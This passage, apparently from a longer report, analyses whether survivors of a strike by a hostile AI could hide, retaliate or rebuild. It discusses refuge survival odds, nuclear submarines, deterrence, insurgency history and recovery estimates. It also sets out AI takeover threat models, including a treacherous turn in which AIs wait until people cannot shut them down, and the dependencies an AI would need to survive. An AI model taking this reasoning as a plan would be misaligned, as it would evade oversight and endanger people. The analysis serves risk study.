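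The meaning of "caring a little" also matters. If an AI set aside a fixed share of its resources for people, a billionth would be more than enough. But if it compared every use of its resources and chose the best, a weak preference for people would lose to other uses of those resources. For an AI that could eventually reach billions of galaxies, setting aside a billionth would mean giving up the equivalent of several galaxies. Human generosity includes both kinds of preference, and nobody knows which, if either, a misaligned AI would have.

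Whoever is right, people would be alive because the AI had chosen to spare them, not because refuges had protected them. Those in bunkers would have no better prospects than anyone else it spared.

### After a strike that missed

Take again the 100 groups that each have an independent 5% chance of escaping a strike. If the adversary then has a 10% chance each year of finding and killing each remaining group, the odds worsen quickly:

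| Time after the strike | Chance that every group is dead |
|---|---|
| First day | 0.6% |
| 5 years | 5% |
| 10 years | 17% |
| 20 years | 54% |
| 50 years | 97% |

These figures leave out hunger, accidents, inbreeding and any damage to the climate. They also assume that the adversary never stops. If it broke down after five years, because it could not maintain its machines or had misjudged what it needed people for, there would be a 95% chance that at least one group was still alive. Refuges would then have done what their supporters hope for, since survivors could come out of hiding without facing the adversary.

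Survivors would have much less hope against an adversary that kept acting after the first strike. They might be too well hidden for it to find, or too unimportant for it to look for, but neither would save them if it later made the Earth uninhabitable. Humanity could therefore be extinct within a lifetime even if no single strike would kill everyone.

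## Could survivors threaten or undo a takeover?

Survivors who only hide leave the adversary in charge. To change that, they would have to destroy something it needed or take back some of what they had lost to it. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of restoring their influence over the future. The survivors' strategic value therefore depends less on their number than on whether any of them still have such a means.

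### What resistance would take

Survivors who wanted to fight back would need at least six things. Separate groups would need to communicate to act together. They would need energy for radios, vehicles and workshops, and weapons that could damage what the adversary relied on. They would have to repair their own equipment, because nobody would be making replacements. They would also need to know who had attacked them and what the attacker depended on, and to have enough people to do all this while others grew food.

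The table gives a rough idea of what each kind of refuge would keep in the first months after a collapse.

| Refuge | Communication | Energy | Weapons | Repair | Knowledge of the opponent | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bunker | protected radio links | generator fuel for weeks | small arms | basic | possibly good, if staff saw the attack begin | tens to hundreds |
| Missile submarine | can listen, but sending may reveal it | a reactor | nuclear missiles | limited at sea | very little | about 150 |
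| Antarctic station | radio, and satellites while they work | a year or two of fuel | almost none | good workshops, no new parts | very little | 12 to 190 |
| Remote island | radio | some diesel | a few guns | whatever islanders can improvise | very little | 50 to a few thousand |
| Uncontacted people | none with most outsiders | firewood | bows and spears | nearly everything they use | none | usually tens |
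| New Zealand | national networks | hydroelectricity, limited fuel | small armed forces | many engineers, few imported parts | some | 5.3 million |

The groups that a strike is most likely to miss are generally the least able to threaten or undo a takeover. New Zealand comes closest to having all six, but a country with airports, cities and an army is much less likely to escape a strike than a village in the Amazon. An uncontacted people might escape and survive for centuries, but nobody could reasonably expect it to fight an opponent it had never heard of.

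The need to produce food would limit what the small groups could do, even if they had weapons. Suppose an island has 200 people, 120 of them fit to work, and four out of five of those workers have to farm and fish. That leaves 24 people for everything else, including nursing, teaching and mending the boats.

### The example of Rotterdam

The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection to RAND's study is that killing everyone is the wrong test. People who seize power by force seldom kill everybody in the territory they want. They show enough strength, and destroy enough of their opponent's ability to resist, that the rest give up. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, after which a country of nine million surrendered:

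1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%.

The same share of today's world population would be about a million people. The Observatory adds that an AI might need even less force if it could shape what people believed, or use stolen money to pay them to do its work.

The figure leaves out the German ground invasion. By 14 May, the day of the raid, German troops had broken the main Dutch defensive line and their tanks had reached the edge of Rotterdam. The queen and her ministers had already left for London. The fighting also killed more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers. The Dutch army was already losing when the bombing, and the threat to bomb Utrecht too, hastened its surrender.

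The Dutch commander could also sign surrender terms with a German general and expect most people's lives to go on, because Germany wanted Dutch farms, factories and railways to keep working and needed Dutch people to run them. An AI with no use for human labour would find it harder to convince people that it would spare them if they surrendered. People who expected to die either way might fight on, though some would surely take any chance of living a little longer.

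The surrender did not end all Dutch resistance. Troops in the province of Zeeland fought for several more days, and the navy, the merchant fleet and the government in exile were able to carry on because they still had the Allies to work with.

Rotterdam is weak evidence that a takeover would need very little violence. The occupation that followed supports the Observatory better, because it is strong evidence that people who surrender may not be safe. The Germans and their collaborators murdered about 102,000 of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands, nearly 90 times as many people as the raid had killed. They used Dutch population registers to find their victims and Dutch trains to deport many of them. An AI in control could likewise kill people later, as the Observatory warned.

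### Submarines and the second strike

The crew of a missile submarine is the best example of survivors who would still have power. They might number only 150, but they have weapons that could destroy many cities.

Strategists call retaliation after a surprise attack a second strike. A country that can carry one out gives its enemies a strong reason not to attack. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), which applies Cold War reasoning to civilisations around different stars, describes submarines as nearly invulnerable second-strike systems. It cites one judgement that being able to destroy any ten cities in reply would be enough to deter an attack.

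*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the logic as an equation. Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of attacking, D the damage from retaliation and π the chance that the first strike destroys the victim's ability to retaliate. The attacker breaks even when

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0,

so attacking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π.

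If I is 1, D is 1,000 and π is 50%, the prize must be worth more than 1,002. Hidden submarines raise this threshold by making π small. The paper uses the equation to show why nuclear deterrence differs from a race to build advanced AI. In such a race, a country that holds back cannot punish a rival for going ahead, and a misaligned system would ruin both countries.

Britain has planned for its submarines to be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons even after its government is destroyed. In *United Kingdom* (2019), an account of the country's nuclear command system, Rear Admiral John Gower explains that each new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each missile submarine. The commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed both the government and its means of sending orders. The submarine carries everything it needs for a launch, including information on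 a wide range of potential adversaries.

According to Forces News, the letters are handwritten and identical, and each is kept in a safe inside another safe. Gower argues that the letters deter an enemy whatever the prime minister has written, because the enemy can never rule out an order to retaliate.

The possible instructions in British prime ministers' letters to nuclear submarine captains are less certain than many accounts suggest. 20 Working Days' *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (2026) repeats four that the Guardian reported in 2016: retaliate, use your own judgement, go to Australia, or join the Americans if they are still there. Forces News' list also includes an order not to retaliate. When 20 Working Days asked the Ministry of Defence for documents about the options, the ministry replied in July 2026 that it had none and suggested trying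 the Cabinet Office.

James Callaghan, who held office from 1976 to 1979, is the only prime minister to have discussed his choice in public. According to the Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics*, he would have supported retaliation, but only reluctantly and as a last resort.

After a total simultaneous strike, no one in the United States or Australia would respond either, so a commander whose letter directed the boat to an ally would have to decide alone.

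### Whom would the crew strike?

A submarine commander would first have to establish what had happened. Arms Control Wonk (2007) quotes an account in which the crew listen for radio broadcasts but cannot radio for instructions, because an enemy submarine might hear them. One of the last checks, made over several days, is whether the *Today* programme on BBC Radio 4 has gone off the air.

Silence would be good evidence of a disaster but would not identify the attacker. The letters date from a time when the likely culprit was obvious. In a nuclear attack, satellites can detect the launch and scientists can examine the debris. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper with funding from Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that AI may lead to weapons that are much harder to trace, or to disinformation that hides who used them. Software can also now imitate a familiar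 presenter, so a voice on the radio would be weaker evidence than it was in 2007.

Participants in a RAND exercise struggled with the same problem, despite having far more information than survivors would. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, in which they played senior advisers to the US president during a worldwide cyberattack. They favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. According to RAND, they did not learn until about a week into the game that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Even then, many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so widely.

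The participants at least had a working government around them, whereas a submarine commander would have a radio receiver, a crew in shock and a list of potential adversaries that presumably contains only countries. British missiles have had no targets in peacetime since 1994, so someone on board would have to choose targets.

If a strike had killed 99.99% of people everywhere, roughly 14,000 would still be alive in Russia. A crew that wrongly blamed Russia might kill many of them and leave the AI unharmed. Gower writes that a missile in flight cannot be redirected or destroyed from the ground. Unless the crew had clear evidence of who attacked, holding fire would almost certainly be the better choice.

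### Deterring an adversary without cities

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* casts doubt on whether deterrence would work against a rogue AI at all. Deterrence works only if the opponent notices threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. An uncontrolled AI might not have an incentive to respond this way, and once it could copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy, even military force might have little effect.

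The first half of that argument is weaker than the second. An AI that could plan a strike on all of humanity would presumably be very good at weighing costs. The threat of retaliation could deter it if retaliation could spoil its goal, even if it didn't fear death or care about cities. It is harder to judge how much the survivors could destroy.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five "survival dependencies" of an advanced AI: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies. The AI needs all five to operate worldwide, but fewer might keep it running in one place. Like Buterin, Gruetzemacher sees a chance of deterrence, in his case if people could credibly threaten to shut these systems down and had prepared to live without them. Deterrence could fail against an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon, because it would have less to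 lose by taking a large risk.

In the deterrence equation, the threshold depends heavily on these physical systems. With I at 1 and π at 50%, cutting D from 1,000 to 10 lowers the threshold from 1,002 to 12. An AI that relied on a few chip factories and data centres would have a lot to lose, while one with spare copies and its own power supplies in hundreds of places might lose very little.

Survivors who retaliated would face the same coverage problem as the AI. Suppose the AI has working copies at 100 sites, and each site has an independent 5% chance of surviving the attack. The chance of destroying them all is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, the same figure as for a strike on 100 refuges. Like refuges, the sites might share a weakness, such as a single power grid. But the AI could restore its full abilities from one copy if it still had the machines to run on, whereas a human population would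 need generations to recover.

Gruetzemacher warns that even a successful shutdown might not last. Dormant copies could start up again when people reconnected their computers, so the surest solution would be to leave the networks off indefinitely. He expects that a widespread shutdown of power and factories today would endanger billions of people, so he reserves it for the worst emergencies. After a strike that had already killed almost everyone, far fewer people would depend on those systems, and survivors on a remote island might hardly notice the shutdown.

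But submarine crews would also be far from any switch that could turn the AI off. Their missiles could reach distant targets, and Gruetzemacher mentions nuclear weapons as one possible way of forcing a shutdown if nothing else remained. But that threat could deter an attack only if the AI believed beforehand that some crews would survive, identify it correctly and know what it could not do without.

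### Holdouts and partisans

Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda arrived on Lubang, a small island in the Philippines, in December 1944 with orders from the Japanese army not to surrender. After American troops landed, he and three other soldiers hid in the hills. They saw leaflets announcing the end of the war but took them for a trick. One man surrendered in 1950, and police and search parties killed the other two in 1954 and 1972. Onoda fought on until 1974, when his former commander came to the island and ordered him to stop.

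Hiroo Onoda was a very capable survivor. After 29 years on the Philippine island of Lubang, his rifle still worked and he had never run out of ammunition. He and his companions had killed about 30 people there, but nothing they did affected the war, which Japan had lost in 1945. Shoichi Yokoi, who hid on Guam until 1972, and Teruo Nakamura, who hid on the Indonesian island of Morotai until the end of 1974, didn't affect it either.

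Other small groups have done serious damage. In February 1943, nine Norwegians broke into the Vemork plant in occupied Norway and destroyed equipment that produced heavy water for German nuclear research. They fired no shots and all got away. But Britain had trained them and dropped them by parachute with intelligence about the plant. The Germans restored production within months, but later abandoned the site because of air raids.

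The Yugoslav Partisans relied less on outsiders. They captured many of their early weapons, built an army of several hundred thousand and controlled large parts of the country. From 1943, however, Britain and the United States sent them weapons, and in 1944 the Soviet army helped them take Belgrade.

Researchers who have compared insurgencies think outside help is usually important. The defence scholar Jeffrey Record, in *Beating Goliath* (2007), found that insurgents had very rarely beaten a determined and capable opponent without it. *How Insurgencies End* (2010), a RAND study of 89 conflicts by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki, found that losing a state sponsor typically crippled an insurgency.

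After a total simultaneous strike, survivors would have no sponsor. They might find plenty of weapons in abandoned army depots, which would partly make up for this. But nobody would send spare parts, train new fighters or bring a friendly army to turn sabotage into victory, and stored fuel would eventually go bad.

Guerrillas also usually depend on a large civilian population that feeds them, hides them and passes on information, but after such a strike that population would be dead. A weaker side often wins by making the war so expensive or unpopular that the occupier withdraws. This might not work against an AI, which might have no public to tire of the war and nowhere to withdraw to.

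Vemork is therefore the more useful precedent, because the saboteurs did not have to defeat the German army to destroy something it could not quickly replace. Survivors could hope to do the same only if they knew of a similar weak point that the adversary still had.

### Winning without superintelligence

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, even if none of them was much smarter than a person.

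He imagines an AI that can do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Developing it takes about 10^30 calculations, and running one copy takes about 10^14 a second. The computers that developed it could therefore run

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

of its work, or more than 300 million years. In other words, they could run over 300 million copies for a year. That would be about 6% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to pay for more.

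If people noticed that these AIs were hostile, they could attack the sites that held most of the servers. Karnofsky therefore expects something like Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which the AIs wait until they have property and computers that people can't easily shut down. The AIs might recruit human allies with threats, tricks or honest promises of better treatment later. Like Finnveden, Karnofsky doubts that having several AIs would protect people if the AIs worked together.

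Before a strike, there would be about 27 people for every AI copy. If 820,000 people survived and all the copies kept running, there would be about 370 copies for every person. But copies on a server cannot do physical work such as repairing telephone lines, and the strike would have killed many of the people who did that work for them.

### An attacker that still needs people

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need to run its own mines, chip factories, power stations and repair robots. Until AIs reached that point, they would face the difficulty that AI Impacts raised about an early strike. Cotra adds that they might take over before then and keep control while people still did essential physical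 work.

Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI will become self-sufficient in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He is cautious partly because delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago and still haven't. He thinks humanoid robots lack people's sensitive hands and, above all, their durability, since a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week would be a poor replacement for a worker.

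Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the know-how is unwritten. Cotra replies that companies will have good commercial reasons to train AIs on this work, and that more capable AIs could learn the rest by trial and error.

Their disagreement matters for how much power survivors would have. Cotra asks whether an AI economy might need only a few thousand people, wearing cameras and earpieces and following AI instructions. Lee thinks it would need tens of millions, because the jobs that robots cannot finish are scattered all over the world, and people would have to be on site to do them, for example at a mine in Chile.

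If Lee is right, a strike that killed 99.99% of people would leave the AI with far too few workers, even if all 820,000 survivors obeyed it. The shortage would be worse for rare skills. A chipmaker with 80,000 employees would have about eight left, who might never have met.

Survivors with essential skills could then threaten the AI by refusing to work, which might give them more power than any weapon they had. The AI could try to coerce them, but it would have to keep them fed and reasonably healthy. The Observatory's argument about conquest suggests that the AI would have done better to take control without a strike and keep billions of workers.

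An AI might get through a shortage of workers by using the many computers, solar panels and spare parts that people had left behind. With no human customers, it would need only a fraction of them. If its chips lasted six years in constant use and kept well in storage, running a tenth of them at a time could make the stock last 60 years. That might be long enough to build better robots. But the AI would be vulnerable during that time because a few hundred machines would be doing all the repairs, and damage that an industrial economy could easily repair could be fatal to it.

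Survivors therefore have the most power over an AI that needs people, but such an AI also has the least reason to attack everyone. It might still attack too early if it overestimates its own abilities or expects people to shut it down.

### The threat of a second AI

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that even a self-sufficient AI might not leave people alone, because a humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another. People might pose no danger by themselves, but a second superintelligence could. Killing people might be easier than securing everything the AI owned against whatever they built next, or watching them closely enough to stop them.

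In the comments, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputes how many resources security would take. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter estimates that an AI could assign several superintelligent police officers to every person using relatively few resources. Like Greenblatt, Christiano thinks a weaker AI would have more reason to kill people, particularly if it had to frighten them into backing down or was fighting other AIs.

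Soares's argument is strongest when people still have AI laboratories, either before a strike or after a takeover that leaves the economy intact. It applies much less to survivors in a forest or on a small island. By Karnofsky's figures, developing his AI on one powerful graphics processor, which can do roughly 10^14 calculations a second, would take more than 300 million years. With 1,000 salvaged processors, it would take over 300,000 years. Even if better methods cut the work by a factor of 10,000, survivors would need to keep all 1,000 running for about 30 years, with half a megawatt of electricity and a steady supply of replacements.

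They would also need programmers who didn't have to spend those years growing food. Their descendants might recover the necessary industry over generations, but an adversary that was still active would have all that time to notice. A country such as New Zealand could pose a threat much sooner if it survived with its power stations and computers working. By Soares's reasoning, it would therefore be the most dangerous place for an AI to ignore.

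Survivors might avoid most of this work by finding a trained AI. Developers publish some capable models for anyone to download, and copies on disconnected hard drives could survive if the networks failed. Ignoring its memory needs, Karnofsky's AI could run on a single processor, and a few solar panels could supply roughly enough power for it.

One friendly AI copy would still face hundreds of millions of hostile ones. But it could teach medicine and engineering, help repair old equipment and perhaps work out what the adversary depended on. The survivors would have no laboratory to test it in, and they would have to decide whether to trust it after another AI had killed almost everyone they knew.

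## Could survivors rebuild a technological society?

If nothing hunted the survivors, they could turn from fighting to rebuilding. They would first have to feed themselves and raise children, then pass on enough usable know-how to their descendants. Rebuilding power stations and factories would take far more people than keeping the species going would.

### Starting again from foraging

Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, argues that a hundred people could not run an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one. Skills and machines are worth little without the other skills and machines they depend on, so a nuclear engineer may be worth millions to a rich country but nothing to a poor one. Specialization also requires a large population. The International Labour Organization's standard classification has 436 groups of occupations, and a hundred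 people, some of them children, would fill less than a quarter of them if each worked in a different one.

Hanson therefore expects a tiny population to retrace its ancestors' path. It would hunt and gather until it was large enough to farm, and return to industry only when its farming population was large and dense. Once people were farming and sharing inventions, he thinks they would regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. By his figures, early farming populations doubled about every thousand years, so in that time 100 people would become

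100 × 2^20 ≈ 105 million,

which is fewer than were alive in Roman times. But survivors who understood hygiene and crop rotation might grow much faster than ancient farmers did. At 1% a year, they would reach the same number in about 1,400 years.

Hanson thinks it matters little "on a cosmic scale" whether recovery takes one thousand years or a hundred thousand, as long as somebody survives to begin it. He would therefore stock a refuge with "real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers" and the tools they use, because modern machines would soon break down. These people would have to wait patiently until it was safe to come out. They might take turns in the refuge and keep their skills fresh in a protected region the rest of the time.

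One critic accused Hanson of proposing to imprison and enslave people of colour so that white society could regenerate. Hanson replied that he had meant hiring skilled foragers and farmers. Even willing recruits would have to spend part of their lives away from the land that their skills depend on.

### What a refuge would add

Hanson's plan assumes that the refuge holds the only survivors, which Beckstead doubts. If many people outside survived, they would probably include uncontacted peoples who forage or farm, as well as ordinary farmers, hunters and people who already live off the grid. Most of the disasters he considers would also leave houses, mines and grain stores intact, so the refuge's supplies would add little.

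Beckstead thinks a refuge could improve coordination among survivors. One survivor might have seed, another a plough and a third the knowledge of when to sow, but they could not help one another if they lived hundreds of kilometres apart. The people in a refuge would have all three in one place and already be used to working together.

Beckstead also considers a famine with enough food for some people but not everyone. Fighting, or pressure to share equally, might leave nobody with enough. A secret, well-stocked refuge could avoid both problems, but so could an armed group that seized a grain store.

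After a total simultaneous strike, food would at first be less of a problem than coordination if food stocks were intact, because so few people would be left to feed. A submarine crew has a chain of command and good mechanics but probably no farmers. A forest community can feed itself, but it does not need a power station and may not want one.

### How a small group loses skills

A small group can lose skills it started with. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) explains this with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners do better through luck or experiment. In a large group, the best learner will probably surpass the teacher, giving the next generation a better example to follow. In a small group, even the best learner usually does worse than the teacher, so the skill declines.

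If N people are learning the skill, its average level changes in each generation by

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N),

where α is how far the most common result falls short of the teacher's skill, and β measures how much learners' results vary. The skill holds steady when this equals zero, which requires

N = e^(α/β − 0.577).

Skills that are hard to copy have a high α/β, and the number of learners needed to maintain a skill rises steeply with this ratio. A skill with a ratio of 4 needs about 31 learners, one with a ratio of 6 about 230, and one with a ratio of 8 about 1,700. If all 155 people on a missile submarine learned the same craft, they could maintain one with a ratio of up to about 5.6. In practice they would have to divide many crafts among themselves, leaving fewer learners for each.

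Henrich's main example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, he argues, Tasmanians had lost or never developed bone tools, fitted winter clothing, nets and barbed spears. At one site, Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago and one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago, after which bone tools disappeared. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period, which fits the model, because simple skills can survive in a population too small for complex ones. Henrich estimates that the island had about 4,000 people at European contact, and so perhaps 800 to 1,000 learners for a typical craft.

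Some archaeologists argued that Tasmanians gave up these things because they were of little use in a cold, coastal climate. Henrich replies that the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived further south, used nets, barbed spears and bone-tipped arrows. One of their arrows took 14 steps and seven different tools to make.

Critics dispute both the history and the model. In *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology*, Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016) deny that Tasmanian technology was dramatically simpler than that of other Aboriginal Australians. Henrich had credited mainland groups with hundreds more tools than the Tasmanians, but no group whose tools researchers have counted had that many. Among hunter-gatherers generally, they find that the environment explains tool complexity better than population does. The evidence that Tasmanians once fished is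 also uncertain, since some of the old fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered.

Read and Andersson (2020), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, object that the model works only if some people are implausibly skilled. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment that is also evidence against the model. Paper planes flew further over successive generations when each learner had one earlier maker to copy, but not when learners had two or four. The extra examples may have given people too much to remember.

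These objections weaken the case for a fixed minimum number of learners more than the general worry about small populations. Collard and colleagues accept that some evidence from food-producing societies fits the idea that population size matters, and most survivors would need to farm. *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (2026) still treats the Tasmanian loss as a hypothesis, but cites experiments and cross-cultural comparisons in which population size limited complexity. It studies innovations in northern South America by people who lived in dispersed households with few or no towns, which is encouraging for scattered survivors.

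Contact between groups can partly make up for small numbers. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*, which simulated these groups over 120,000 years, found that they could keep useful skills through hard times if they adopted them from distant groups at least as fast as they lost them. A travelling blacksmith could therefore be as valuable to several villages as a new marriage partner. Losses can also be sudden. *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution, the descendant process* (2025) describes technology as building up gradually, with occasional leaps and drastic losses. A settlement could lose blacksmithing if its only blacksmith died before training anyone.

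### Would collapse lead to extinction?

Survivors would have to get through the first few decades before they could rebuild anything. The fullest attempt to estimate their chances is *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), by Luisa Rodriguez. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that nobody may have spent more time on this question than she has.

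Rodriguez considers three catastrophes and asks whether each would lead to extinction within about a generation.

| Share killed | First survivors | Other damage | People expected to remain | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | none to infrastructure or climate | tens to hundreds of millions | exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | major damage and severe cooling | hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | very unlikely |
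| 99.99% | 800,000 | extensive damage and temporary climate change | probably tens of thousands after later disasters | fairly unlikely |

Survivors would start with what Rodriguez calls a grace period, when they could live on the food, medicines, tools and fuel left behind. If billions survived, these supplies would last only months to a year, and she expects many people would die fighting over them. The 800,000 survivors in the third case would have enough for decades, and spoilage would be a bigger problem than shortage.

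Survivors would use this time to learn to farm, fish and hunt. That can be difficult. Over 100 members of the Franklin expedition slowly died in the Arctic, where Inuit hunters had lived for thousands of years, because they did not know the local techniques. Rodriguez found that a popular survival handbook contained nearly all the knowledge that would have saved several such expeditions, or a close substitute for it. Between one and two billion people already live by small-scale farming, so some survivors could probably teach the others.

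Survivors might be too scattered to form lasting communities. If 800,000 people were spread evenly over the world in bands of ten, each band would have an area about the size of Oxfordshire to itself. Rodriguez expects many bands to meet anyway, because people would gather near water, roads and abandoned cities. They might avoid one another for years out of fear of disease or violence, but she doubts that thousands of bands would all do so for a generation.

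Her estimates rely on the same arithmetic of independent groups as the case for scattered refuges. If 800,000 people lived in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be

0.99^800 ≈ 0.0003,

or about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 it would be 45%. Rodriguez acknowledges that these figures are too low if the groups' fates are linked.

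She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without damage to the climate or infrastructure. That gives some support to the forecasters who counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction.

Rodriguez says her analysis is broad but often shallow. She reports spending an hour or two on each question about violence, and about an hour on whether 800,000 people could withstand droughts, storms and disease. In a comment on the post, the researcher Carl Shulman agreed that extinction through collapse was very unlikely, but thought she had been too pessimistic about the mildest case, in which half of humanity dies and nothing else changes. Each survivor would then have twice as much stored food, and people could abandon the worst half of the farmland.

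The 99.99% case most closely resembles a strike that narrowly failed. But Rodriguez leaves out second catastrophes, so her "fairly unlikely" would not apply if the attacker struck again.

### Would industry return?

Farming began separately in several parts of the world after the last ice age, so it would probably begin again if people ever lost it. It is less clear that industry would, because it arose independently only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whom Beckstead cites, argues that certain cultural practices in science and industry were essential. If they had not developed in Europe, there might never have been an industrial society anywhere.

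If Mokyr is right, survivors who knew modern science would have a better chance of rebuilding industry than communities that had always avoided it, although Beckstead adds that even they might fail. He thinks sheltering such people may be the most plausible way for a refuge to help humanity recover fully from a disaster such as an engineered pandemic.

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, Rodriguez (2022) describes a wider disagreement about what industrialisation requires. Some historians think a growing population with money to spend was enough, and that the Roman Empire or Song-dynasty China could have industrialised with better luck. Others think industry also needed abundant resources, and a third group, including Mokyr, adds the right institutions and culture. The question is hard to settle from history because British methods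 spread so quickly that no other country had much time to industrialise independently.

Survivors would, however, know that engines and vaccines were possible, and they would have examples to copy. The first precise metal screw threads took two or three centuries of gradual improvement, but survivors who found one could use it to cut more. The world has roughly 1.5 billion motor vehicles, or about 1,800 for each of 820,000 survivors, so scrap metal would last a long time.

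People cannot always reproduce a technology just because they have an example of it. Rodriguez notes that people in the Torres Islands of Vanuatu once lost the ability to build seagoing canoes, and that Europeans mostly forgot how to make concrete for centuries while Roman buildings still stood around them. She expects books to prevent many such losses. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and books in dry places could last for centuries.

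Books preserve instructions better than they preserve practical skill. Timothy B. Lee guessed that people might need decades to restart chip factories, even if the machines and textbooks were intact and billions of people outside the industry were still alive. A few thousand farmers would find it far harder. They might also be too close to hunger to risk a harvest on a new method, even one that would feed them better.

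### Coal, charcoal and scrap

People have already dug up much of the coal, oil and sulphur that was easiest to reach. Hanson thinks this would matter little because growth rates do not seem to depend much on natural resources. Rodriguez expects it to slow recovery but not prevent it. In 2018, one American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons of coal, twice as much as all of Britain produced in 1850. Survivors with picks and carts would get much less than the mine's enormous machines did, but they could still reach the coal.

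Survivors could also make charcoal, though that takes a lot of forest. If a hectare grows four tonnes of dry wood a year, matching the energy in Britain's coal of 1850 would take about 19 million hectares, or most of the area of Great Britain. Turning the wood into charcoal would waste much of that energy. The world's forests could supply a million people this way, but not billions. Rodriguez thinks there is enough fuel to rebuild once or perhaps a few times, but is less sure about repeated collapses.

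She worries more about a warmer climate. She wrote most of the draft in 2019 and 2020, and when she published it in 2022, she warned that parts were probably wrong. By then she thought permanent stagnation was more likely than she had before, mainly because extreme warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

### Months, decades and millennia

The things survivors could use would run out at very different rates.

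| What survivors have | How long it might last |
|---|---|
| Stored food shared among billions | months to a year |
| Petrol and diesel | about 5 and 10 years |
| Most medicines | 1 to 10 years |
| Adults who remember how things worked | 50 to 70 years |
| Wooden and brick buildings | decades, sometimes a century |
| Books in dry places | centuries |
| Reinforced concrete | several centuries |

Rodriguez's best guess is that industry would return in 100 to 3,700 years. Her pessimistic guess, which assumes Britain's industrial revolution was a lucky accident, is 1,000 to 33,000 years. Except in the most optimistic case, everyone who remembered the old world would be dead long before then, and their descendants would depend on teaching and books.

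She starts from the roughly 10,000 years between the first farms and the first factories, then multiplies her guesses about how much each advantage would speed up recovery, which makes it 3 to 90 times as fast. Most of the gain comes from a factor of 5 to 10 for surviving institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method. She calls this factor very speculative. Without it, her best guess would become about 1,100 to 18,000 years, and the upper end would be close to Hanson's 20,000.

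These totals could be very different in the early decades. Rodriguez estimates that with good tools, fertiliser and crop rotation, one farm worker could feed five other people. On the island with 200 people and 120 workers, about 33 would then have to farm, leaving 87 for everything else instead of 24. With 87 people free, the settlement could run a school and a forge, and might still have both when the last survivors of the strike died.

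### Rebuilding in a world the AI still holds

These estimates all assume that the catastrophe has ended. Rodriguez puts the chance of eventual recovery at 97% to 99.99% by comparing how long recovery would take with a natural extinction risk of about one in 870,000 a year. A hostile AI that kept acting could pose a yearly risk thousands of times higher.

Suppose a group that lives quietly has a 0.1% chance each year of being destroyed, while one that rebuilds quickly has a 1% chance because it is harder to overlook. If the quiet group needs 3,700 years to restore industry and the busy one needs 100, their chances of lasting that long are

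0.999^3,700 ≈ 2.5% and 0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

The yearly risks are invented, but they show that Hanson's indifference to delay makes sense only if no adversary is using the time. Rebuilding quickly could also be dangerous. If rebuilding raised the yearly risk to 5%, the busy group's chance would fall to 0.6%.

Preserving skills would also make hiding harder, because groups would need to grow, trade and exchange teachers. More people would then know where the other groups were, and the discovery of one group could endanger them all. Groups that stayed small and apart would be safer from a common disaster but more likely to forget how to make things.

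An AI might allow some rebuilding. By Nate Soares's reasoning, the greatest threat to it would be people who could build a rival AI, so it might ignore villages and workshops but stop anyone from making computer chips. People could then live for centuries with ploughs, books and perhaps electric light. In Sienicki and Sienicki's view, that could still be permanent disempowerment.

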